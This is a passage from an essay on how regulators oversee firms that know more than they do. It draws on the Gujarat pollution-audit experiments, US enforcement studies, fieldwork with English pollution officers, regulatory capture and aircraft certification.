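Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which the plant chooses and pays. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to find out what happens when plants neither choose nor pay their auditors.

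On paper the old system was strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and a certificate that the board renewed every two years, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running. The board could decertify a firm that filed false reports, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants in the study that stayed under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices some auditors can't have been taking all the required samples. The board believed the reports were inaccurate and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry had gone to court to abolish the audits,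 arguing that the board never followed up on them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. For 233 of them, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

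The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants. The auditors did not know that such visits could happen, and the researchers did not pass the results to the board. The study therefore had both auditors' readings and independent readings for both groups of plants, which is rare in research on enforcement.

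Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 percent of plants over the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

| Chimney readings just under the limit | Auditors | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
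| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

An auditor can easily invent a figure just under the limit, which shows compliance without looking too good to be true. At plants under the old system, about 56 percent of the independent readings across all pollutants met the standard, but auditors reported that about 85 percent did. Under the new rules, the gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5.

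In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports under the two. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules, so the rules did not simply attract better auditors. These firms could measure pollution accurately all along, and whether they did so depended on who hired and paid them and on whether anyone checked.

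The experiment cannot show which part of the package caused its effects, because every treated plant got all of it. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A plant could pay off an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with back-checks. An assigned auditor whose fee was too low could not afford to take the samples.

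The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Yet the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest fifth of plants, while those slightly over the limit hardly changed.

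The board's own penalties probably explain this. Its sanctions, from mildest to harshest, were a letter, a citation, a closure notice, and an order cutting off the plant's electricity. The board used the two harshest in less than 10 percent of cases where inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, and in over 70 percent of cases where they found one at more than ten times the limit. The threat was real, since the board had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the sample plants in the year before the study. Accurate audits exposed the worst polluters to penalties the board was already willing to impose, but added little risk for other plants.

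The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on the audits. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings are real. Between a quarter and a third of the plants filed no audit each year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty plants. They also warn that the engineering colleges might begin to collude with the auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists the board's involvement from the beginning among the reasons the findings had some influence on policy. But a regulator that invites researchers to check its auditors may not be typical.

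The reform also depends on a measurement that a second engineer can repeat ten days later. If an auditor instead gives an opinion, such as that a company's safety procedures are adequate, there may be no back-check to tie a bonus to. Rotation can also be expensive when auditors have to learn a complicated firm, as accountants do with a client's books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that such auditors should probably stay for several years. The reform's overall cost is a smaller concern. A tentative estimate puts it at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, and the reform would be worth having even if those figures were far off.

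### Extra inspections at random

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at about the same time, on the board's own inspections. According to J-PAL's design summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, it covered 960 plants in three districts, and the researchers randomly chose 481 for extra inspections, with no input from the board. Each of the 481 got at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The extra visits brought these plants up to the legal minimum, which the board had lacked the staff to meet, and gave them more than twice as many inspections as the other 479.

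Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that additional inspections raised compliance only slightly. They attribute this to poor targeting. Most of the randomly chosen plants were not extreme polluters, and the board reserved severe punishment mainly for plants that were.

When the board chooses which plants to inspect, it spreads its inspections very unevenly. Half of the plants get fewer than one a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. Duflo and colleagues model how the board selects plants and how plants respond, and estimate that inspections the board assigns itself reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. The experiment did not test this directly, since no group of plants got extra inspections of the board's choosing. The experimental data determine key quantities in the model, but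 the threefold figure still depends on the model being about right.

The result bears on the random targeting in Friesen's model, which appeared to cost very little. Friesen's firms were all alike, so the agency lost nothing by choosing among them at random. In Gujarat a few plants were far dirtier than the rest, and the board had some idea which. But Duflo and colleagues find that the board's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. An agency's discretion is only as useful as its information about the firms it oversees, and it has little information about opaque ones.

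Taken with the audit experiment, this suggests that adding inspections helps little when the agency will do little with the results. Both experiments changed how much the board knew, and plants reacted where the new information could lead to a serious penalty.

### One fine and the other mills

American water regulators get compliance data from the plants' own reports, which large plants file every month, so the records include violations in months when no inspector came. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, used these reports to follow 217 pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills were in 23 jurisdictions, some under state agencies and others under EPA regional offices.

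Enforcement was light. The files contained 423 violations of the limits on two common water pollutants, and just under half of the mills had at least one. Regulators imposed 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations, ranging from $500 to $600,000 and averaging $48,000. They also issued 44 formal notices and orders without fines. Inspectors visited each mill about once a year.

Shimshack and Ward tested whether a fine changes the behavior of mills that did not have to pay it. They estimated how likely each mill was to violate its limits in a given month, depending on whether the regulator had recently fined that mill or any mill in the same jurisdiction. Because regulators watch troublesome mills more closely, they controlled for each mill's average record of inspections, fines and emissions, and so relied on changes over time. The chance of a violation fell by about 64 percent across the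 whole state in the year after a fine, and the effect was about 27 percent in the second year.

The reduction was about 67 percent at the fined mill and 64 percent at the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Apparently the managers of other mills heard about the fine and concluded that this regulator was prepared to punish violations. Harrington's model leaves out this effect because each firm reacts only to its own record, and a study that followed only the fined mill would miss most of what the fine achieved.

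Whether a state fined anyone at all affected violations much more than the size of the fine did. A fine 1 percent larger reduced violations by a further 0.11 percent, so doubling it would reduce them by roughly 7 percent.

Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from the formal notices, either on the mills that received them or on others. There were only 44 notices, so an effect could have gone undetected, but the statewide estimate is fairly precise. By their figures, the 95 percent margin of error rules out a notice having even a tenth of the effect of a fine. This is some evidence against the idea that firms respond to each step of an enforcement pyramid. A regulator may still need notices as a legal step toward a fine, but mills seem to have learned little from a notice alone about the regulator's willingness to go further. An additional inspection reduced violations, though by much less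 than an additional fine, and the effect faded after a year.

The size of these numbers is uncertain, partly because they come from 24 fines by eight authorities. Regulators also tend to fine mills after a period of unusually many violations, when some improvement would probably have followed anyway, although this is less of a concern for mills that were never in trouble. The result is similar in a raw comparison, where violation rates were 62 percent lower in the years after a fine than in other years, but that comparison would have the same bias.

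The other concern is that the mills wrote the reports themselves, and a fine gives a mill more reason to falsify its figures as well as more reason to comply. Shimshack and Ward point out that employees who lie risk prison. They also looked for signs of lying by comparing months when an inspector was present with months when none was. If mills usually understated their emissions, the reported figures should have been higher when an inspector was present. They were not, and mills also did not report more violations in the presence of an inspector after a fine.

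This is a rather weak test. Shimshack and Ward report that only about 40 percent of inspections involved sampling or biological testing, and that inspectors had to discuss their plans with management before starting. A mill could have cleaned up for the visit, which Shimshack and Ward acknowledge they would not detect, or kept misreporting while the inspector only read its paperwork. They write that the ideal test would be a secret, random check by the regulator. The surprise visits in Gujarat were very nearly that, and they showed that 29 percent of audit readings were falsely compliant. The comparison shows how much fabrication can go unnoticed in plausible reports, but it does not prove that American mills lied, because they faced much harsher penalties for false reports.

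### Escalation under the Clean Air Act

The fines in the paper-mill study were rare and irregular. For air pollution, the EPA escalates enforcement more systematically, using a policy that resembles Harrington's two groups. It can designate repeat offenders "high priority violators", which face heavier fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how effective this policy is.

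Dirty plants are the ones that receive the designation, so simply comparing plants with and without it would be useless. The researchers also could not observe a country with the same plants but no escalation. They therefore built a model in which a plant decides each period whether to invest in equipment that reduces pollution. Investing costs money now, while delaying risks fines and the designation later. The researchers then estimated the costs that best explain what real plants did. If plants tend to invest when they are close to being designated, for example, that indicates how much they want to avoid the designation. Unlike Harrington's model, this one allows the costs to differ between plants. The researchers found that investment, fines and the designation were all costly for most plants.

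The researchers used those estimates to simulate a policy without escalation, in which a plant's past no longer affected how the EPA treated it. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep the damage constant, the EPA would have to collect fines more than six times as large. These large effects support Harrington's case for targeting repeat offenders.

This may be consistent with the water study of paper mills, even though a mill's own fine added almost nothing there. Plants under the Clean Air Act could see in advance that another violation would make things worse, and could invest to avoid it. Mills in the water study learned about their regulator from any fine in the state, including their own. In both cases, plants seem to have reacted to what they expected the regulator to do next.

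The simulation's results depend on the assumption that plants would behave in an unfamiliar regime as the model predicts. The simulation also uses records of air pollution, where inspectors have defined standards to enforce. Some of the apparent gain could come from better concealment, as in Heyes's model, because a plant that hid its emissions would look the same in these records as one that had reduced them.

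### Drug factories

Drug manufacturing is closer to the problem of the opaque firm. An inspector cannot tell by looking whether a batch of tablets is contaminated, and laboratory tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. American law gets around this by regulating how factories operate. A drug counts as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. The FDA therefore only has to show that the plant was badly run, which its inspectors can see.

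The law is also unusually strict about secrecy. Since 2012 a drug has counted as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, so a company that keeps inspectors out cannot legally sell what it makes there. The law makes the adverse inference automatic, so the FDA does not need to find out what the company was hiding.

At the end of a visit, FDA inspectors give the managers a written list of what they found, on Form 483. The company normally has fifteen business days to reply if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The FDA classes the inspection as needing no action, voluntary action by the company or official action. A warning letter is public, and the agency may refuse to approve new drugs from the same factory until the company fixes the problems. If the company still does not fix them, the FDA can stop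 imports from a foreign plant, or ask a court to seize products or shut down production. Many of these cases end in a consent decree, an agreement under which a court supervises the corrections.

For most of this process, the company has to explain why the problem occurred and how it will prevent another, and the FDA judges the answer largely on paper until inspectors return. The ladder is weakest at its first step, because it only works on problems that an inspector has written down.

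The economists Jeffrey Macher, John Mayo and Jack Nickerson, who have studied FDA inspections of drug plants, stress that inspectors are not interchangeable and that an agency can narrow the information asymmetry by its own efforts. This helps regulators but makes their records harder to interpret. If a new inspector with better training lists twice as many faults at a factory, the factory will appear to have declined even if its conditions have not changed.

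### Written demands to banks

Bank supervisors have more access than almost any other regulator. They can read a bank's internal files and question its staff, and at the largest banks they work on site all year. When Federal Reserve examiners find a weakness, they have traditionally demanded a correction in writing, as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank's directors must respond by a deadline. Supervisors can escalate to formal orders, fines and limits on what the bank may do. The written demands are confidential, so depositors and shareholders do not find out when a bank ignores one, and all the pressure to comply has to come from what the supervisor might do next.

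When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 of these findings open, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review a month later. Examiners had noticed serious problems, including weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk that depositors would leave, but the review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. In the earlier formula, d was reasonably high and the threat was weak. An outsider who saw only the number of open findings could not have known whether the bank was badly run or its examiners were unusually diligent.

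*Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 article by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, separates the effect of the examiner from the condition of the bank. Many banks with state charters alternate between federal and state examiners on a schedule fixed in advance, so both examine the same bank under the same rules, whatever its condition. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Since the banks were the same, the difference must come from the examiners. Banks also reported worse loans under federal examiners, which suggests that tougher supervision changes what a firm admits as well as what the supervisor concludes. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners.

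### Estimating what inspectors miss

Without rotation, researchers can still try to estimate undetected violations statistically. Jonathan Feinstein, an economist, developed a method called detection controlled estimation and in 1989 applied it to inspections of American nuclear plants. The method assumes that a violation is recorded only if the plant breaks a rule, which depends on the plant, and the inspector notices, which depends on the inspector. If different inspectors visit similar plants, researchers can compare their records to get some indication of how much each one misses. Feinstein found that the inspectors differed considerably.

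A small example shows how far this can go. Suppose two inspectors visit the same mix of plants, and one records violations on 40 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent. If v is the share of plants in violation and d₁ and d₂ are the two detection probabilities, then

v × d₁ = 0.40 and v × d₂ = 0.20

so the second inspector notices half as much as the first. But v could be 40 percent, with a first inspector who misses nothing, or 80 percent, with one who misses half. The comparison gives the ratio of the two detection probabilities and not their level. To get the level, the researcher has to assume something about how violations and detection vary, and the data can say little about whether that assumption is right.

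Rotation has the same limit, because federal bank examiners might be twice as alert as state ones and still overlook a problem that the bank has hidden from both. The back-checks in Gujarat did better because they measured the pollution itself, without relying on the auditors' honesty. Accidents and bank failures also reveal hidden problems, since a firm can seldom hide such events, but they are rare and come too late to be of much use to the inspector who missed the cause.

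## Fieldwork with inspectors: warnings, bargaining and bluff

An inspector who finds oil leaking into a ditch can record a violation, or can tell the foreman to fix the leak before a second visit on Friday. If the foreman fixes it, the agency's files may show only two visits. The formula for recorded violations therefore needs one more factor, the share of noticed violations that inspectors choose to record. In the example of 1,000 firms, inspectors noticed violations at 30. If they recorded one in five, the files would show 6, even if they had persuaded all 30 firms to comply.

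Black (2001) reports in *Managing Discretion*, a review of research on enforcement officers, that officers tend to take more samples and issue more notices when their managers judge them by those numbers.

Researchers who accompany inspectors can watch the bargaining that comes before the paperwork. They can hear an officer threaten a company with prosecution and ask the officer afterwards whether the threat was serious. But they see roughly what the officer sees, so they will usually miss any violation that a firm hides from the officer.

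### Pollution officers on English rivers

Keith Hawkins, who came from criminology, spent thirty months studying the officers who controlled water pollution in England, and described their work in *Environment and Enforcement* (1984). According to Halliday and Schmidt's *Keith Hawkins and Environment and Enforcement* (2010), he approached the officers as an interested outsider who knew nothing about the job, and watched their routine dealings with firms.

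On paper the officers had a lot of power. Under a 1951 Act, anyone who polluted a river, or discharged into one without official consent, broke the law whether or not they meant to. Reiss (1985), in *Compliance Without Coercion*, a review of Hawkins's book, explains that the water authorities also set the limits, by licensing dischargers and negotiating the terms of each license, known as a consent.

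Hawkins describes two ways of enforcing such a law. Under a sanctioning strategy, the officer tries to establish whether someone broke the law, and who, in order to punish them. Under a compliance strategy, the officer tries to get the pollution stopped and bargains with the polluter about how and when. The English officers followed the compliance strategy and prosecuted only as a last resort.

They had practical reasons for this. Much of the pollution happened because a supervisor forgot to pass on an instruction or a temporary worker was covering for someone on holiday, and a conviction would not prevent the next slip. Treatment equipment takes time and money to install. Black reports that officers also expected magistrates to side with farmers and businessmen, since some magistrates were farmers or businessmen themselves. Even a successful prosecution could leave the authority with a ruling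 that allowed more pollution than it wanted.

Reiss and Black describe how a difficult case could proceed. The officer first had to work out whom to bargain with, because in a large company the person legally responsible for a spill was probably not the one who managed the process and almost certainly not the one who caused it. The officer might then accept a temporary standard, short of full compliance, and give the company time to improve. If later visits showed that the company was not keeping its side of the bargain, the officer could threaten legal action, which Hawkins saw as a way "to concentrate the collective mind" of an organization. The officers did prosecute firms that persistently failed to comply. Black, following Hawkins, says that they were then punishing the firm's defiance of the authority more than the pollution itself.

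The threats were often bluff. Reiss writes that the officers knowingly exaggerated both the likelihood and the severity of a penalty. They bluffed because the real penalties were too light or outside their control, and because the legal process was slow. Economists' rule that a firm complies when c ≤ p × F, where c is the cost of complying, p the probability of a penalty and F its size, helps to explain why this worked. A manager has to act on what p and F seem to be. Suppose a firm could stop a discharge for £1,000, the authority would really prosecute in 2 percent of such cases, and a court would impose a fine of £500. The expected fine is £10, so a well-informed firm that cared only about money would go on polluting. If an officer leads the manager to believe that the chance is 50 percent and the fine £2,500, the expected fine seems to be £1,250 and the firm complies, at no expense to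 the authority.

The actual incentive seems to have been weak. *A Socio‐Economic Approach To Water Pollution Law Enforcement in England and Wales* estimates the effluent tax that would have restricted discharges as much as the consents did. If firms minimized their costs and only the risk of litigation restrained them, the tax would have been barely above zero, though according to the article, its data need careful interpretation.

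In Black's words, "Bluff only works if it is never called," so the officers had a reason to avoid court even when they would have won. In Shimshack and Ward's study of American paper mills, a single fine reduced violations across a whole state, but the fines averaged $48,000. An English authority that won only a trivial fine might have shown every other firm in the area how little a prosecution would cost them.

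Officers who protected the sewers worked in a similar way. Genevra Richardson, Anthony Ogus and Paul Burrows studied how they enforced the limits on trade effluent, the liquid waste that firms discharge into public sewers, for an article and a book, both titled *Policing Pollution* (1982 and 1983). The officers had all trained in science and saw themselves as technical advisers, not policemen. Here too the law did not require proof of intent, but the officers cared a good deal about whether a firm had meant to break the rules.

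Bridget Hutter, who studied environmental health officers and later factory, railway and air pollution inspectors, divides the compliance strategy into two styles. Persuasive inspectors explain and coax, and accept that compliance may take a long time. Insistent inspectors also explain, but they set clearer limits and turn to sanctions sooner, still mainly to get the problem fixed. Workload has some influence on the style, since an inspector with too many firms can save time by issuing a notice instead of explaining what needs doing.

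Hutter and Hawkins both found officers who overlooked occasional breaches by firms that generally complied. This resembles the bargain in Heyes and Rickman's model, in which an agency ignores one violation to get compliance elsewhere. Judged by penalty figures alone, such an agency would appear to be doing nothing.

The fieldwork provides less evidence on whether warnings reduce pollution. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal notices to paper mills. A warning from an officer whom the manager knows and expects to see again may well work better than a notice in the mail. Watching officers negotiate cannot settle this, because a researcher would also need pollution readings from similar firms that had received no warning.

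### Two visits

Hawkins's officers tried to hold the threat of the law in reserve, but Michelle Pautz, an American researcher, was present at a visit where officials raised it early. *There's Something Happening Here* (Pautz, 2008) describes this legally required inspection of a fuel storage depot. The employees were visibly unhappy to see the officials. While the officials checked the permit records and looked over the site, the staff stopped work to watch, and some phoned the company's headquarters. Executives then arrived and complained about the inspection.

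The officials found a problem with the level of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and told the staff that enforcement action was likely to follow. Both sides lost their tempers and accused each other of errors and of breaking protocol. Nobody discussed how to deal with the PCBs, and both sides began preparing for further confrontation.

The threat may have been genuine, and the company may have cleaned up later because of it. But the people best placed to explain where the PCBs came from now had a reason to say as little as possible. An overseer who needs the firm's help to understand a problem loses more from this kind of quarrel than one who can trace the cause alone.

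Pautz contrasts this with a visit to a yacht builder that had called the agency itself. Ammonia in the company's waste water had put it in breach of its permit, and its staff could not find the source. They were delighted to see the officials, and together they found the source and fixed the problem that day. The visits differed in more than the officials' manner, because the yacht builder wanted to solve a problem it did not understand and had nothing to gain by keeping quiet.

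### What inspectors report about firms

Most American inspectors say their work is more like the visit to the yacht builder. Pautz and Rinfret (2012), in *The Lilliputians of Environmental Regulation*, surveyed state environmental regulators about how they get on with the firms they oversee, and 1,238 people in 17 states responded. The table shows some of the results. Three rows add up to 99 percent because of rounding or unanswered questions.

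| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| My interactions with firms are adversarial | 4% | 19% | 76% |
| It is hard to get information from firms | 11% | 36% | 53% |
| Regulators can rely on firms for ideas and insights | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| Interactions are best when firms recognize my authority | 32% | 40% | 27% |
| Regulations must be enforced as written to be effective | 56% | 30% | 13% |

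The last row comes from Rinfret and Pautz (2013). *Environmental Regulators on the Front-Lines* also found that only 38 percent of the regulators thought they should be tough. The figure was 55 percent among those who worked on air pollution and 25 percent among those who worked on solid and hazardous waste. Rinfret and Pautz link differences like this to the rules, since air regulations are among the most thorough and waste regulations give states more room to vary them.

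The inspectors see cooperation as compatible with the threat of enforcement. One from New Hampshire advised colleagues to "wear the white hat until you need to wear the black hat", and added that firms talk to each other about inspectors. An inspector with a reputation for fairness can therefore expect a better reception at the next site, presumably better than one who makes empty threats would get.

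The survey has two weaknesses. Pautz and Rinfret invited all fifty states, but only 17 took part, and some of the others said their staff had no time. The inspectors were also describing their own work, which matters most for the question about information. An inspector can tell when a firm refuses to answer but not always when it leaves something out, so a thoroughly deceived inspector might also report that information was easy to get.

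The firms' staff are positive too. Pautz (2009), in *Perceptions of the Regulated Community in Environmental Policy*, found that 86 percent of the facility staff in the study, from places as varied as prisons, landfills and dry cleaners, called their contact with inspectors positive, and about 70 percent said they trusted the inspectors. Since people may give the answers they think they should, Pautz, Rinfret and Rorie (2016), in *Understanding the Regulatory Thicket*, asked both sides to react to hypothetical situations. The results again suggested that firms comply only if the two sides cooperate, but also that the two sides see their dealings somewhat differently.

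For *Regulation as an opportunity for learning and small business development*, Borley (2022), who had trained as an environmental health practitioner, observed six inspection visits to small businesses in Britain and then interviewed the inspector and the business operator separately. Operators often learned from the visits, especially when the two sides had a real conversation, and inspectors could learn too. The timing of the visit and its first few minutes mattered a great deal. Borley lists fear among the obstacles to learning that operators named, but not among those that inspectors named. With only six cases, this is no more than a hint that inspectors may not notice how threatening they seem, even when they mean to be helpful.

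### A manager's attitude as evidence

An officer who visits a factory a few times a year has to guess what happens there in between. In the British studies, officers base this guess on the people they meet. They consider how much time and money the company spends on compliance, how its managers and workers talk about it, and how quickly staff leave. They also consider what Hawkins calls the firm's enforcement career, meaning its past record, its honesty with the agency and its response to earlier demands. This resembles Harrington's two groups, except that the officers sort the firms themselves and pass a firm's reputation on to colleagues who have never met it. A firm that expects to deal with the same agency for years has good reason to protect that reputation.

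Inspectors sometimes judge companies on thinner evidence. Hutter found some judging a company's finances by the size of the cars in its parking lot. The officers Hawkins studied expected trouble from farmers and from small urban companies run by "self-made men". Inspectors in other studies expected the worst of scaffolders and second-hand dealers, and tended to expect engineers and chemists to comply. That expectation would have been wrong about the Volkswagen engineers who helped the company cheat on emissions tests.

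A cooperative manager is weaker evidence of compliance than a clean laboratory sample. Suppose 30 percent of firms are in violation, and an officer finds a cooperative manager at 90 percent of the compliant firms and 60 percent of the others. After meeting a cooperative manager, the officer should lower the chance of a violation from 30 percent to about 22 percent. A clean sample from a test that catches four violators out of five would lower it from 30 percent to about 8 percent. If violating firms learn that inspectors like cooperative managers and make sure to provide one, a good impression is no longer evidence of compliance. The firms Heyes describes, which build spotless areas for inspectors, use equipment to create the same impression.

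Officers' preferences can also distort their judgment. Richardson, Ogus and Burrows noticed a "striking coincidence" between the officers' preference for cooperation and the causes they gave for violations, which were mostly ones that cooperation could fix. An officer who dislikes going to court has a reason to conclude that the manager made an honest mistake. This weakens one of the fieldwork's main findings, that most violations come from ignorance or incompetence, because much of the evidence for it is officers' opinions.

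The fieldwork gives some grounds for defending the officers. A firm's bad record could outweigh its pleasant manner in their judgment. Hutter found that inspectors distinguished between individuals and sites within the same company. Robert Kagan and John Scholz sorted firms into those that calculate whether to comply, those that object to particular rules on principle and those that are merely disorganized. They recommended that inspectors respond to how a firm behaves, as in the enforcement pyramid.

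That works if the behavior is visible. An officer who suspects that a charming manager is lying about a discharge can sample it. Overseers who can't take such a sample rely more on their judgment of people, as the sociologist John Downer has argued about aviation regulators.

### Firms that know the rules

The officers' bluff worked best on firms that knew less about the law than the officers did. Black, citing Hawkins and an American study, reports that large firms know the rules and the real penalties better and so are harder to bluff. They can also complain to the officer's superiors, lobby politicians or appeal. Most makers of aircraft, cars and AI models are large firms of this kind, and their lawyers can work out p and F themselves.

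Once a firm has done that calculation, only the real penalty matters. *The Relative Efficacy of Coercive and Cooperative Enforcement Approaches* quotes an American workplace safety official who said that if complying costs more than the penalties, companies can take a "catch me if you can" approach. A threat can also fail because the penalty is so drastic that firms don't believe the regulator would impose it. Black gives the example of British Telecom, Britain's dominant phone company. Nobody seriously expected the regulator to revoke its license, but the same threat could be quite credible against one of the many small firms licensed to offer consumer credit.

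Threats may still be useful against large companies for a different reason. Reiss notes that many pollution problems in large organizations come from management's lack of control over its own operations. In that case a threat can work just by getting a senior person to pay attention, even if it doesn't change the company's calculation of profit, and a manager who wants to fix the problem can use it to get the money. This may have happened at some of the American companies that followed almost all of an agency's non-binding recommendations.

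Reiss objects to the bluffing itself. He argues that if lawmakers make officers responsible for results without giving them adequate powers, the officers will claim powers they do not have, which is an improper use of authority. He wants legislators to provide suitable penalties and hold officers accountable for using them. Ogus and Abbot (2002) take a similar view of the penalties in *Pollution and penalties*. They use an economic model to predict that British environmental agencies would deter too little pollution as long as they relied almost entirely on criminal prosecution. They recommend letting the agencies impose financial charges themselves, as German authorities can, without the procedures and burden of proof of a criminal trial.

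An agency with stronger powers does not necessarily become harsher. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite called one group "benign big guns". According to *Negotiation Versus Litigation* (1987), these agencies had more severe sanctions than all the others and were gentler than most. Their officers could be polite because firms knew what the agency could do. The study shows that severe powers and mild manners often go together, but it does not establish that firms under these agencies complied more.

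### From tolerance to capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. An officer who sees the same managers every month, depends on them for information and has agreed to overlook some of their breaches is clearly at risk. Sociologists of law use the term relational distance for how close two parties are, and Black reports that regulators who are closer to firms use fewer formal sanctions. Grabosky and Braithwaite found fewer formal sanctions among agencies that oversee few firms, agencies that oversee a single industry, and agencies whose inspectors visit the same firms often. They did not find this among agencies that recruit from the industry, although some later studies found that a shared professional background mattered.

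Fewer sanctions could mean that regulators have been captured by the firms they oversee, or that officers get results without sanctions. Critics have often assumed capture. *Compliance with Pollution Control Permits* (1986), about the lower Fraser Valley in British Columbia, describes a familiar complaint that regulators who bargain with polluters end up with weaker controls than official policy calls for, which outsiders then blame on the regulators' ethics. Compromises in England were open to the same complaint. Officers there sympathized with family farms, for which pollution control was expensive, and could accept more pollution where a site was awkward.

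In *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, Pearce and Tombs (1990) criticize the case for the compliance strategy on both logic and evidence. They are not persuaded by its supporters' claims that corporate violations differ from other crimes and that companies are mostly well-meaning but disorganized, and so need advice more than punishment.

In *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally* (1990), Hawkins answers Pearce and Tombs mainly by arguing that companies commit vast numbers of violations, many of them minor, and agencies have few people, so officers have to be selective about punishment. He adds that no single strategy brings every company into compliance. This is a good defense of discretion even if Pearce and Tombs are right about companies' motives, but it does not show that officers select the right firms to punish. Black reports that most studies find agencies readier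 to sanction small firms than large ones. The reasons researchers suggest include large firms' ability to fight back, which is unrelated to how much harm they do.

Some of the evidence favors the officers. Richardson and colleagues found that officers regularly put the harm violations did to the public ahead of the firm's compliance costs, even where an economist would have weighed the two against each other. Both Hutter and Hawkins report that officers demanded full compliance when a breach posed an immediate danger, whoever was to blame.

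Pautz and Rinfret think the worry about cozy relationships between regulators and firms is overstated, and that good relations improve communication and compliance. They tell the story of Beth, a state water regulator whom firms had nicknamed "smiley". Beth hid the nickname from colleagues in case they thought the firms had captured her. A member of her old division had recently been accused of ignoring a manufacturer's gross mishandling of hazardous waste. Pautz and Rinfret intend the story to show how unfair the suspicion can be, but Beth's colleagues could not tell from her manner whether it was justified, and would have had to look at the facilities she oversaw.

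Capture can also come from above, because a superior who does not resist the firm can overrule an inspector who does. For *I am Working for the Good Guys* (2013), Stover interviewed and observed water regulators at a state office in Knoxville, Tennessee, and linked enforcement failures there to politics and a badly organized bureaucracy. Many agencies, however, may not be worth capturing. Braithwaite, Grabosky and Walker concluded in 1987 that most Australian regulators carried out perfunctory inspections, imposed occasional perfunctory penalties, and mattered too little for industry to bother capturing them.

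Agencies can guard against capture by moving inspectors between districts or by requiring a second official to approve decisions. Black notes that moving inspectors prevents long relationships with particular firms. It also loses some of what the inspector has learned, which is a greater loss when the firm is complicated. A second official may not help much, since senior staff sometimes have closer ties to a firm's management than the inspectors do.

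### What the officers could check

The English pollution officers seldom needed to bluff about facts, because they could usually take a sample at the outfall and compare it with the limits in the consent. When an officer hinted at prosecution, both sides already knew, or could soon find out, that the discharge was over the limit. The manager had to guess only what the authority would do about it. Uncertainty about the facts could still add a little pressure, because a manager could not know whether an officer had sampled the river the night before.

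Compromise was less dangerous on an English river than it would be with an opaque firm. If an officer accepted a temporary standard and the company missed it, the officer or a suspicious colleague could find out by taking another sample.

The overseer of an opaque firm may also bluff about facts, for example by hinting that an employee has talked. This is riskier than exaggerating the likely fine, because the manager cannot see the authority's intentions, but people at the firm may know what it did, and one wrong detail would expose the bluff. A vague hint is safer, but it worries only people who know there is something to find, so it does nothing at a firm where nobody has looked for problems.

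## Aircraft and nuclear regulators who know less than the firm

An officer on an English river could usually settle a dispute about the facts by taking a water sample. Officials who certify a new airliner have no check that simple. They can order tests, but engineers disagree about what the tests prove, and the people who understand the aircraft best work for the company that wants to sell it. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, argues that American officials deal with this by judging the engineers instead of the aircraft.

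### What a bird test can prove

Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a jet engine, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Engines are expensive and the FAA can destroy only a limited number, so each test has to recreate the worst collision an engine is likely to meet. Even this apparently direct verification therefore depends on engineers agreeing on what that collision would be.

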